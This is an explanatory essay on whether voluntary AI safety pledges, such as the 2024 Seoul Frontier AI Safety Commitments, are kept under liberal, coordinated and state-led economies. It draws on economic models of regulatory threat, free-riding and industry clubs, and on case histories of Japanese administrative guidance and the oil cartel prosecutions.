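# How relations between states and companies affect whether AI safety pledges are kept

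## What a safety pledge is, and three ways states and companies work together

A safety pledge is a public promise that a company makes, without being legally required to, about how it will develop, test, secure or release artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have made such promises to governments and to one another since at least 2023. Because no law required the promise, something else has to hold the company to it once keeping it becomes burdensome. This might be customers, investors, a court, a trade body, or an official whose goodwill the company needs. The one a company has most reason to worry about varies by country, and political economists have spent decades classifying those differences.

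### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a useful example because companies from very different economies signed the same text. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Of the sixteen initial signatories, nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. In February 2025, the British government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

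*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in the policy archive AGORA, groups the signatories' promises under three outcomes. Under the first, which covers managing risk, each company promises to assess its models from training through to release and to set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promises to explain which safeguards will keep a model below those thresholds and to decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. The most demanding promise is that, "in the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

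The second outcome is accountability inside the company, which has to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do all this. The third is transparency. Companies will tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including the home government (the government of the country where the company has its headquarters). Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework, a document about severe risks, before the next summit in France. The signatories have kept their promises to very different degrees.

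Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the commitments "will ensure" transparency and accountability. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whom governments had chosen to lead an international report on AI risk, also welcomed them but told reporters that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported both remarks. The wording of the commitments supports Bengio's view more than Sunak's, because they are voluntary and include no penalty, inspector or complaints procedure.

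### Four questions inside the word "credible"

A pledge is credible when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. Credibility involves at least four questions, and a pledge can do well on one and badly on another.

Parts of the Seoul text are precise. For example, anyone can check whether a company published a safety framework by the opening of the French summit. The promise to halt development is much less precise, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. It may express the thresholds as capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or conditions of use. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they set no common measure. They also kept the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change in public.

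Anyone can see that a company hasn't published a document it promised, but almost nobody outside the company can see that it skipped a test on an unreleased model, unless an employee talks or an inspector has access. At the Bletchley Park summit, six months before Seoul, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In April 2024 the public heard through a Politico report, recounted by Computer Weekly, that three of the four had yet to provide that access. Under the Seoul text, the home government is the outsider most likely to see what the company keeps confidential, so it has a good deal of influence over whether anyone else finds out.

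The Seoul text gives nobody the power to punish a breach. A company that breaks its pledge may still lose customers or the confidence of investors, and a legislature can respond with a statute, but these consequences depend on where the company operates and who is watching. A pledge is enforceable when someone can both detect a breach and penalise it, and either ability alone is not enough.

State override occurs when a government orders or presses a company to act against its own safety pledge, or simply allows it to. Under the Seoul text, home governments may advise on thresholds, evaluate models and receive confidential details, but the text has no provision for a home government that wants a model sooner than the company's thresholds permit. Not every home government joined the summit's diplomatic agreements. China was not among the ten countries whose leaders, with the European Union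 (EU), agreed the declaration republished by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Nor was it among the 27 nations that, with the EU, agreed the ministers' statement, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The Chinese company Zhipu still signed the company commitments, and Chinese companies later adopted commitments modelled on Seoul's.

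An official with enough power to punish a company for breaking its pledge usually also has enough power to override the pledge and excuse the company from keeping it. A pledge can therefore be highly enforceable at home and still give a rival country little reassurance.

### Liberal, coordinated and state-led economies

In *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), the political economists Hall and Soskice asked how firms in rich countries solve problems that no firm can solve alone. For example, a firm may need money from investors who cannot see inside the business, or want to train apprentices whom a competitor could then hire away. Either way, somebody has to believe a promise. Hall and Soskice drew on earlier research for a list of what makes such promises believable: ways to exchange information, monitor behaviour and sanction those who defect. They added deliberation, meaning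 institutions where firms talk at enough length to know what the others will do. They were writing about finance, wages and skills, not safety, but a company wondering whether its competitors will test their models faces much the same difficulty as one wondering whether they will train apprentices.

In a liberal market economy, firms deal with each other mainly through markets, contracts and courts. Hall and Soskice classify six of the larger developed countries this way: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. Investors judge a firm on published figures, American courts read contracts strictly by their wording, and antitrust law makes cooperation between competitors risky. Before the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, American firms that collaborated closely could be sued for triple damages.

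That leaves little room for an industry association, which represents the firms in a sector and sometimes sets and enforces rules for them. Few American sectors have an association that can get its members to agree on a technical standard, so companies compete to establish their own, and the winner licenses its standard to the rest. An association of AI companies in such an economy can draft a pledge and represent its members to the government, but it has difficulty enforcing rules because a member that dislikes them loses little by leaving.

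In a coordinated market economy, associations, banks and long-term ties organise much of what firms do. Hall and Soskice counted ten such economies and took Germany as their main example. German employers' associations press large firms to take on apprentices and monitor whether they do. This pressure has some force because most firms in a sector belong to the association and membership brings benefits they don't want to lose. Firms also tell an association things they would hesitate to tell a ministry, because the association answers to them. It can monitor its members and, in Hall and Soskice's phrase, "gently sanction" them.

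German courts accept unusually open-ended clauses in contracts between firms if the clauses are based on the prevailing standards of the relevant association. Those standards give the vague wording a definite meaning. A promise to the public is legally different from a contract between businesses, but the practice suggests how a phrase like "adequately mitigated" could gain a meaning that a judge could apply.

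Strong business associations may also make state override harder. Hall and Soskice argue that firms will share information with a government only if they can punish it for breaking a bargain, which they can do where business groups are well established in political parties or in several areas of policy at once. They attribute the failure of successive British schemes for reorganising industry to the British executive, which was so powerful that business groups were reluctant to trust it.

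Hall and Soskice have no type built around the state, and they thought some earlier writers had overstated what governments can accomplish. The idea of a state-led economy, where officials steer firms through ownership, finance, licences and political authority, comes more from research on the developmental state, a government that directs industrial growth through an elite economic bureaucracy. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the best-known case for this concept, using Japan as his example. In *System Change?*, the legal scholar Ginsburg lists the tools Johnson's school emphasises, including selective credit, research cartels and protection from foreign competition. China is the state-led economy that matters most for AI.

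State-led economies also have associations, though their authority probably comes more from the officials behind them than from their members. These associations can pass instructions from officials to companies and information from companies to officials, but it is doubtful that they could discipline a company the officials favour. The lack of stronger associations may still hinder officials. Hall and Soskice cite research on French vocational training which found clear limits to what a state can do without associations capable of monitoring their members.

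### Administrative guidance

Officials often make requests of firms when they could issue orders. Such requests, known as administrative guidance, have no direct legal force, but firms usually follow them because the officials hold other powers over the firms. Japan's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, defines administrative guidance as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which an agency seeks action or inaction from specified persons without formally exercising public authority.

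*Administrative Guidance* (Nakagawa 1998) identifies two essential features of an agency's request: it creates no legal rights or duties, and it must fall within the agency's general remit. It need not belong to a programme that the legislature has approved. An agency responsible for industry could therefore ask AI companies for safety tests years before any statute mentioned them, which makes the method attractive but also leads lawyers to distrust it.

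The statutory definition leaves out why firms comply, but the Act's prohibitions give a fair idea, since legislators rarely forbid what nobody does. Officials must not treat a firm worse because it refused a request, or compel it to comply by hinting at licensing powers that they cannot use or do not intend to use. They must make clear who is responsible for the request and, in most cases, put an oral request in writing if the firm asks. In 2002, Ginsburg concluded that the Act had not fundamentally changed how Japan's bureaucracy and businesses deal with each other.

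### Where the types fit badly

Hall and Soskice offered the liberal and coordinated economies as ideal types at the two ends of a spectrum, and left six countries, including France and Italy, in an ambiguous position. Their scheme focuses on developed democracies, as Hall (2015) acknowledges in *Varieties of Capitalism*, so China lies outside it. Schneider (2007), in *Comparing Capitalisms*, instead proposes four types, according to whether markets, negotiation, trust or command shape relations between economic agents.

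Japan is the hardest country to classify. Hall and Soskice see it as clearly a coordinated economy, but one that works through keiretsu, families of companies from different sectors, while companies within a sector compete sharply. They note that the industry ministry had very limited success when it tried to organise joint research among competitors. Johnson's school gives that same ministry the central role. Other scholars think Johnson overrated the bureaucrats, and Ginsburg prefers to treat business, bureaucracy and the long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party as a single system. Upham's *Privatized Regulation* describes a regulatory style in which agencies delegate power to private parties, which makes the two camps harder to separate.

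The disagreement affects who could punish a Japanese AI company for breaking a pledge. It would be mainly the company's business partners if ties between companies matter most, or the ministry, which can change its mind, if the ministry matters most. Hall and Soskice's account also gives a reason for caution about Japanese industry associations, since competitors in Japan cooperate mostly on less sensitive matters, and safety test results are likely to be sensitive.

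South Korea is a mixed case. Hall and Soskice mention it alongside Japan for its business groups, but its industrialisation from the 1960s is also a textbook case of the developmental state. The EU is a legal order that covers several types of economy, including liberal Ireland, coordinated Germany and ambiguous France. Hall and Soskice thought these differences explained why its members had so often agreed to recognise each other's national rules instead of writing a single set, since each was protecting institutions its own firms relied on. The United States, their model of a liberal economy, fits that description less closely than it did in 2001. Its government has recently intervened more in its AI companies, so state override is worth considering there as well as in China.

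The types help in comparing countries, but they don't prove what causes companies to behave differently. Nine of the first sixteen Seoul signatories were American and one was Chinese, so a difference in conduct between the two groups could easily come from the companies' size, their money or the way they release models. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) examines the AI strategies of 22 countries and the EU as they stood at the end of 2020. Governments' choices of policy instruments varied widely, from self-regulation and markets to a mixture of state investment and regulation. Their approach to public responsibility was largely independent of that choice. The study covers what governments planned, not what companies did, and it sorts states by policy instrument rather than by Hall and Soskice's types. Still, it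 suggests that a country's type may not show how seriously its government takes responsibility for AI.

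## Theory: when a company has reason to keep a pledge

Most of the theory about voluntary pledges comes from the study of pollution. Since the early 1990s, companies and regulators have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements to cut emissions or waste, many of them in Europe, and economists have studied why a profit-seeking firm would keep one. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI companies, though some of the more optimistic results don't. Political scientists have also asked whether the government will keep to the agreement.

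### The threat of a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) model a regulator who bargains with one firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut. If the bargaining fails, the legislature may pass a law. This is a regulatory threat, the prospect that government will legislate or punish if voluntary action fails. Political scientists call it the shadow of hierarchy.

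Let C be what the agreement would cost the firm, L what the law would cost it, and p the probability that the law passes. Refusing the agreement costs the firm pL on average, so it has reason to accept whenever C is less than pL. If the law would cost 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm will accept an agreement that costs less than 50. If the chance falls to 20%, the agreement must cost less than 20.

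Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that there is always some agreement that benefits both a regulator and a single firm. The firm can gain flexibility in how it cuts pollution, and the regulator can save on administration. The two sides generally agree on a larger cut when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that would be best for society, though it may still fall short.

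A weak threat therefore tends to produce an undemanding pledge rather than no pledge. The company may well keep such a pledge, since doing so requires little of it. To judge a perfect record of compliance, an outsider needs to know what the company gave up to achieve it. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, so they were free to promise little.

The inequality is better at explaining why a company signs a pledge than why it keeps it two years later, because both C and p can change in the meantime. A company that made its pledge while legislators were drafting bills may reconsider if the bills fail. Companies can also lower p themselves by lobbying. A safety test that delays a release by a month costs more when a competitor is about to release something similar. The company will keep its pledge only if C is below pL when it decides whether to run the test.

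Some pledges may never have had much threat of regulation behind them. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) looks at programmes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that reach environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these programmes as a cheap and superior way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. The two cases can look alike from outside, since a signing ceremony with ministers present might mean that a law is close or that the government has given up on one.

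Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviews the later research and cites several scholars who expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong threat. But threats also create problems, and the best-studied one arises when there is more than one firm.

### Free-riding

A law usually applies to a whole industry, including the firms that kept their promises. Each firm would therefore like the others to do the work needed to prevent legislation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, working paper 2003, journal article 2008) models this problem with a regulator that caps the industry's total emissions. If emissions exceed the cap, every firm will pay an emissions tax high enough to bring the total down to the cap.

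The model's simplest case has two identical firms. A firm that emits e units earns 100 − (10 − e)², so without any policy each firm emits 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. A tax of 4 per unit would lead each firm to cut its emissions to 8 and earn 64 after tax. If both firms instead join a voluntary agreement and cut to 8, they pay no tax and earn 96 each. If only one joins, the other still emits 10 units, so the participant has to cut to 6 to keep the total at 16. The participant then earns 84, while the free-rider earns 100.

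The agreement survives with one firm making the entire cut, because neither firm can now do better by changing its decision. The free-rider's payoff would fall from 100 to 96 if it joined, and the participant's would fall from 84 to 64 if it left, because the industry would then fail to meet the cap and trigger the tax.

Dawson and Segerson prove that something similar holds for any number of identical firms. The group that lasts is the smallest one whose members are at least as well off as they would be under the tax. Each member stays because the agreement would collapse without it. If we extend their example to five firms, with the same tax and proportional cut, two firms make the whole cut and three do nothing. The two participants earn 75 each, more than the 64 they would earn under the tax. With five firms, it is also possible that nobody takes part, because no firm could profitably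 meet the target alone. Even when the agreement works, it wastes money. In the two-firm case, profits before tax total 184, against 192 under the tax, because one firm makes a deep and expensive cut while the other makes none.

This result is fairly hopeful for pollution, since the industry can meet its target despite the free-riders, but much less hopeful for AI. One factory's emission cuts can make up for another's emissions, but extra testing at one AI company does little to offset a dangerous model released by another. A safety pledge therefore needs something closer to full participation. In Dawson and Segerson's model, full participation is stable only when the loss of a single firm would make the agreement unprofitable for the rest.

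### Associations that police their members

A 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which Dawson and Segerson quote, found that small and medium-sized firms tended to free-ride a good deal when they took part through a trade association, although some economists expect such associations to solve the free-rider problem. An association that only lobbies has little to threaten its members with. *Interest group organization* (2002) describes associations ranging from pressure groups that may exist only briefly to organisations that regulate their members' behaviour.

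*Private interest government* (Streeck and Schmitter, 1985), which covers ten Western industrialised countries, asks whether the state could hand certain public responsibilities to associations in particular sectors. An earlier version of their best-known essay, *Community, market, state and associations?* (1984), treated associations as a fourth source of social order, alongside the more familiar community, market and state. The state gives an association public status, such as a guaranteed seat when officials draft rules, the right to certify products, or a legal duty on firms to join. In return, the association disciplines its members in ways that serve public policy.

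Public status gives the association a benefit it can withdraw from members. A firm will hesitate to leave the body that certifies its products. Members also accept the association's discipline because they expect a ministry's rules to be worse, so the arrangement still depends on the threat of regulation.

Streeck (1983), in *Between Pluralism and Corporatism*, described such a bargain in West Germany. The state could strengthen business associations by setting rules of political influence that favoured them. The associations gave officials information and expert advice, and helped formulate and even carry out what was effectively public policy, while still lobbying for their members.

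These roles conflict. *The Organization of Business Interests* (Schmitter and Streeck, 1981), a research design for comparing associations across countries, distinguishes what an association must do to keep its members from what it must do to keep its influence with government. The members, who pay the dues, would generally like lenient rules, while the officials who grant the association its status want results. The conflict would probably be severe in AI because so few companies build frontier models. An association that expelled one of the largest would lose a good part of its income and much of its claim to represent the sector.

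### Clubs and shared reputations

Firms may also police each other because they share a reputation. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) treat a voluntary programme as a club in the economist's sense. Members gain a good reputation, a benefit that is non-rival (one member can enjoy it without using it up) and excludable (the club can keep it from outsiders). A firm could take the same measures alone, but customers and regulators might never notice, whereas they recognise an established programme's name. Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, using data on about 3,700 American facilities.

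Because members share a reputation, misbehavior by one harms them all, so they all have a reason to want inspections. But each also has a reason to cut corners, because it keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the damage to the shared reputation. Without inspections, a club is likely to attract companies that want the badge but don't intend to change anything.

*Green Clubs*, by van 't Veld and Kotchen, analyses a further problem, the size of the club. Each new member that meets the standard does some public good but makes the badge less distinctive, and therefore less valuable to existing members. The paper compares clubs sponsored by governments, industry and environmental groups. Even with perfect monitoring, a government that cannot control its club's size may prefer to leave sponsorship to industry if the benefits to the public are low enough.

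Governments can offer members of their programmes more than a good reputation, most obviously relief from burdensome rules. Yet Coglianese and Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, which they attribute to how agencies design the programmes. Presumably, agencies that offer larger benefits also set stricter entry requirements.

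By these standards, the Seoul commitments are a large club in which no one checks whether members comply. Most of the best-known developers belong, so a customer choosing between them learns little from a company's signature. Membership would do more for a company's reputation if outsiders could see which members had kept their promises.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Five identical AI companies have made the same safety pledge. Keeping it costs each company 40. A law would cost each company 100, whether or not it had kept the pledge. Each company that breaks the pledge adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a law, which reaches 50% if all five break it.

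| Situation | Cost of keeping the pledge | Expected cost of breaking it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies decide together | 40 | 50 | Keep |
| One company decides alone | 40 | 10 | Break |
| An association catches half of breaches and imposes a loss of 70 | 40 | 10 + 35 = 45 | Keep |
| The same association, with a foreign rival outside the pledge | 60 | 10 + 35 = 45 | Break |

If the five companies decided together, they would keep the pledge, because keeping it costs each of them 40, while the expected cost to each if they all break it is 50. But a company deciding for itself saves 40 by breaking the pledge and raises the risk of a law by only 10 percentage points, which adds 10 to its expected cost, whatever the other four do. All five therefore break the pledge, and each ends up with an expected cost of 50 instead of 40.

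In Dawson and Segerson's model, some firms stay in because the tax is certain if the industry misses its target, and each participant knows that its own departure would cause the miss. In this example, no company's breach alone decides whether a law is passed. Officials could change that by announcing that a single breach is certain to bring a law. A company thinking of breaking the pledge alone would then face a cost of 100 and would keep the pledge even without an association. But it may not believe the announcement, because the legislature would also be punishing the four companies that kept the pledge.

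An association can make up the difference if it detects enough breaches and penalizes them heavily enough. In this example, it catches half of all breaches and imposes a loss of 70 for each one caught, which adds 35 to the expected cost of a breach. Detecting breaches is likely to be harder than penalizing them, since outsiders can seldom see that a company has skipped a test. If the association caught only one breach in ten, the loss would have to exceed 300 to make up the difference, which is three times what the law itself would cost.

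Now suppose that a foreign competitor has made no such pledge, and that the delays from testing cost each domestic company some customers. Keeping the pledge then costs a company 60, while breaking it has an expected cost of only 45. The companies would also rather break it if they decided together, since each would expect to lose only 50 if they all did. An association that answers to its members would then have little reason to go on policing the pledge. Even if joint failure were certain to lead to a law, a company would still do better by breaking the pledge. Each breach would add 20 points to the risk, for an expected cost of 20, and the association's 35 would bring the total to 55, which is still less than 60.

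### The state's own promise

In these models, the government punishes failure and otherwise leaves companies alone. The models don't account for the government overriding a pledge, though officials powerful enough to enforce a pledge can usually also set it aside.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied a similar difficulty in seventeenth-century England. A king powerful enough to protect his subjects' property was also powerful enough to seize it, and his lenders knew this. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave Parliament much more control over the Crown, lenders became willing to lend the government far more. A ruler can try to earn such trust through a record of good behaviour, but North and Weingast thought that good behaviour rarely survives a serious shortage of money, and that rules the ruler cannot escape work better. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*,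 which summarises their article, says more generally that the same rule has different effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government will override a company's pledge. A rival country can then expect the pledge to be kept at most half the time, however strict the inspectors are. If the company would keep it 90% of the time when left alone, the chance falls to 45%. That probably still overstates how much the rival can rely on the pledge, because governments are most likely to override it when the race is close, which is also when the rival most needs it to be kept.

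Better domestic enforcement can raise the nine out of ten towards ten, but it does nothing to prevent the override. It could even make the problem worse if it gives officials more discretion over companies. Limits on government also have a drawback, because a court or legislature that can stop an override can also block or delay the law whose threat gives companies a reason to keep their pledges. A partial solution is to let people outside the executive act on a breach, for example by suing the company, which would make it harder for officials to forgive the company quietly.

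### Leaders who pay for broken promises

The public may punish a leader even when no court can. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance in which a leader can fight, give way or raise the stakes at any point. A leader who gives way is punished at home, and these "audience costs" grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who is bluffing therefore has reason to give way early, so each side learns how serious the other is by seeing whether it keeps going. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon took democracies to be the usual example of states with strong audiences, and this became a standard argument that democracies make more believable commitments.

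Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, objected that earlier research had treated very different autocracies as alike, and identified three conditions for audience costs. Domestic groups must be able and willing to coordinate against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader could be removed. Powerful members of a ruling party can sometimes meet these conditions as well as voters can. Using data on militarised disputes between states, Weeks found that democracies were no better at signalling resolve than most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included personalist regimes and certain monarchies, where the leader can keep the elite from organising. Unstable autocracies and new democracies were also exceptions, because outsiders cannot easily see the threat of removal.

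Regime type may be too crude a measure of audience costs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates these costs country by country and finds that they also depend on other factors, including a free press. It also finds that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because a leader who cannot easily back down can frighten an opponent into backing down. Higher costs also discourage opponents from starting disputes, and the overall effect of larger audience costs worldwide would be more peace.

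These studies are about threats of force, so they apply only loosely to AI safety pledges. Overriding a pledge would hurt a leader politically only if the leader had backed it in public and voters or party colleagues heard about the override and objected. It is far from obvious that they would object, since people who want their country to stay ahead in AI may approve of an override. A leader who has promised to win the AI race could even suffer audience costs for slowing down.

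### Predictions for the three types of economy

Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, classify governments by how the state treats associations, and part of their scheme matches the three types of economy fairly well. Where the state merely tolerates associations, they may lobby parliament but may not claim authority to make binding decisions, which is roughly the position in a liberal market economy. Companies there are close to the second row of the worked example, where a law is a distant prospect and nobody disciplines a company that defects. They can be expected to keep their pledges when legislation looks close or when customers and investors can see a breach, and to neglect them otherwise. However, independent courts and a free press should make an override harder to carry out and to hide.

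In a coordinated market economy, the state shares public authority with associations, so the association in the third row is more plausible. Hall and Soskice argue that well-established business groups can punish a government for breaking a bargain, which also suggests more protection against override. Two other works give reason to doubt the prediction. Wagemann's *Breakdown and change of private interest governments* (2012) examines how Europeanisation, globalisation and liberalisation have affected even long-established arrangements of this kind. Streeck's *From National Corporatism to Transnational Pluralism* (1991) argued that the European institutions lacked the capacity to sustain such bargaining above the national level. A German association might discipline German developers, but it has no obvious way to discipline an American company that sells its models in Germany.

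In a state-led economy, the state controls the associations, so enforcement depends on officials. They can punish a single company and leave the rest alone, which a legislature usually can't do. This largely removes the free-rider problem. If officials notice half of all breaches and impose a loss of 100 on the offender, the expected loss from a breach is 50, more than the 40 it costs to keep the pledge. Enforcement should therefore be strong when officials want the pledge kept and very weak when they don't. How far a rival could rely on such a pledge would depend partly on Weeks's conditions, especially whether anyone in the ruling elite could punish a leader for overriding the pledge and whether foreigners could tell that this was possible.

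The best direct evidence on the regulatory threat in Europe comes from *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of environmental self-regulation in two industries. The threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once they had averted the legislation, the threat weakened, and the two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. If AI companies behave the same way, they will rush to sign pledges when a law is near, and what they do afterwards will depend mostly on what their customers reward.

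Even a strong threat of legislation sometimes fails to produce self-regulation. Niclas Meyer studied intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of means such as ship, rail and road. The European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible, and public bodies had a comparatively high degree of control over the private rule-making, yet the intended self-regulation didn't follow. This is hard to explain with the single-firm model, because one firm only has to compare two costs, while a real industry also has to agree on a rule.

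## Case histories: industry associations and administrative guidance before AI

Governments were asking industries for promises long before AI companies made any. In these cases from Japan, Europe, the United States and China, officials or industry associations tried to make companies keep their promises without a law specifying what the companies had to do. For each promise, it helps to ask how precise it was, who could see a breach, who could punish one, and whether the state could set the promise aside.

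These cases are famous, usually because something went unusually well or badly, so they can't show how often a mechanism works, only how. Statistical studies of programmes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care are better suited to measuring frequency. The hazards also differ from those of AI. Officials could count a mill's bales of yarn and weigh a car's exhaust, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. The Japanese and Chinese promises were mostly about output, prices and competition, so they apply to safety only by analogy.

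### Japan: requests with something behind them

In 1952, as cotton yarn prices fell, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) recommended that the major spinning mills limit their combined output to 150,000 bales a month, and suggested a maximum for each mill. No statute backed the recommendation, so a mill could legally have ignored it. But MITI also allocated imports of raw cotton, and it announced that it would cut the import quota of any mill that didn't cooperate. All the mills cut production, and the price soon steadied. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (Yoshikawa 1983) gives this as a typical example of officials using administrative guidance to create a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit output or fix prices.

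MITI controlled imports through the foreign exchange law, which Chalmers Johnson called "the single most important instrument of industrial guidance and control" that the ministry ever had. Ministries also granted licences. Nakagawa describes how, before accepting applications for a cable television licence, officials would ask the likely applicants to agree on which of them should apply, and then license that company. Each division of a ministry looked after one sector, usually through its trade association, so a firm that refused one request would soon need something else from the same officials.

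Yoshikawa also mentions a simpler reason that firms complied with guidance to form a cartel, which is that they usually wanted one. It raised their prices and gave them official cover. Upham argues that informal enforcement can be brutally effective for a while but lasts only if members gain much more from complying than from acting alone. The mills' obedience is therefore weak evidence that companies will follow a request that only costs them money, as many safety requests would.

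The best-known test of MITI's power came in 1965, when demand for steel was weak. The six largest steelmakers agreed to cut output and then asked MITI to endorse the cuts, hoping that its endorsement would protect them from prosecution and hold them all to the agreement. Sumitomo Metals wanted its exports left out of the quota, and in November it announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI threatened to reduce Sumitomo's imports of coking coal. In most accounts, including Johnson's, Sumitomo then backed down.

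Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo had won. The company held two months' supply of coal and wanted to produce about 10% more than its quota allowed. MITI kept supplying enough coal for the quota, so the reserve could cover the extra steel for twenty months. By January 1966 the ministry had agreed to overlook the 55,000 tons that Sumitomo had exported above its allocation. That August the company said it would ignore any limits that continued into October, and MITI dropped them by the end of the month.

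Miwa and Ramseyer think officials' other tools were weak as well. The Japan Development Bank, a public lender, made more than a third of its loans in the 1960s to ocean shipping. Yet the fastest-growing shipping company, Sanko Steamship, had given up government loans in the mid-1950s because it disliked the controls that came with them. Miwa and Ramseyer also dispute the cotton story. They say the law required MITI to allocate foreign exchange according to how many registered spindles a mill had, which left it little discretion. Hundreds of tiny firms ran unregistered spindles on resold cotton, and by 1961 they produced nearly 15% of the industry's output.

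Courts set limits on officials when someone sued. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI had illegally refused an export permit for industrial equipment bound for trade fairs in China. The ministry had wanted to respect a Western embargo, but the statute allowed it to consider only direct economic effects. The mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, was even convicted of a crime for denying water to a developer who wouldn't donate to the city's schools. The Supreme Court was more lenient towards officials in a 1985 case that Nakagawa discusses. It allowed them to delay a building permit while they encouraged the developer to negotiate with the neighbours, but only until the developer clearly and sincerely refused. Even a lawful delay of that kind might be expensive for a company in a hurry to release a product.

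Miwa and Ramseyer show convincingly that a determined firm could beat the ministry. Their conclusion that officials had hardly any influence is less convincing, because a firm that complied quietly left no dispute for newspapers or courts to record. The legal scholar John Haley took a position between theirs and Johnson's. According to the review essay *Authority with Power*, Haley held that the Japanese state could seldom coerce and relied on persuasion and consensus, but that the law still gave it some leverage.

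The production quotas were precise promises, and the ministry collected output figures, so it could see most breaches by the large firms. Punishment was uncertain if a firm was willing to fight. The quotas also lasted only as long as the ministry wanted them, as the steelmakers who had kept to theirs learned in August 1966.

### The oil cartel cases

After the oil crisis of 1973, Japan's courts had to decide whether companies could be guilty of collusion if officials had asked them to coordinate. As supplies tightened, oil companies repeatedly agreed on prices and output, and they continued after the Fair Trade Commission (FTC), Japan's antitrust authority, told them to stop. In 1974 the FTC asked prosecutors to charge twelve companies and their trade association, the first time it had sought criminal penalties for a cartel. The defendants replied that they had followed guidance from the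 Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI).

In September 1980, the Tokyo High Court held that MITI could lawfully guide each company separately but could not issue guidance inviting the companies to act together. It convicted the twelve companies of fixing prices, gave their executives suspended prison sentences of four to ten months, and imposed fines of 1.5 to 2.5 million yen. The court also considered the association's allocation of production among refineries illegal, but acquitted the association because it had good reason, in the circumstances, to think its conduct was lawful.

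In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of all the defendants except two companies and one executive. It accepted that guidance could sometimes excuse an agreement that would otherwise break antitrust law. According to Nakagawa, the guidance had to deal with an emergency on the scale of the oil crisis, no statutory method could be adequate, and officials had to act appropriately. The oil companies' defence failed because they had gone beyond MITI's instructions by jointly deciding exact prices within the range it had set. Writing in 1998, Nakagawa knew of no judgment that had excused anyone on this ground.

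The judgments leave room for an official to ask each AI company separately to run a safety test. They offer less reassurance to companies that meet to settle the details among themselves, an issue that antitrust disputes over AI have since revived. Courts may well be more lenient about a shared safety test than about a shared price, but a ministry's involvement from the start did not protect the oil companies.

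The case also shows how much punishment can depend on politics. In 1968, when the FTC resisted a merger between two steel companies, the governing Liberal Democratic Party threatened to reorganise the commission, and the merger went ahead with some changes. By 1974 the public was furious about rising prices, the party's majority was slim, and the commission had an unusually forceful chairman. Even then, the fines were trivial for oil companies. Consumers also sued, but in two of the cases the judges accepted that there had been a cartel and still refused damages, because oil-exporting countries might have caused the price increases, Multinational Monitor (1981) reported. Until 1977 the FTC could order a cartel to stop but had no effective way to take back the cartel's earnings. An amendment that year introduced a surcharge, which for manufacturers was 2% of sales during the cartel.

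### Associations that took over from the ministry

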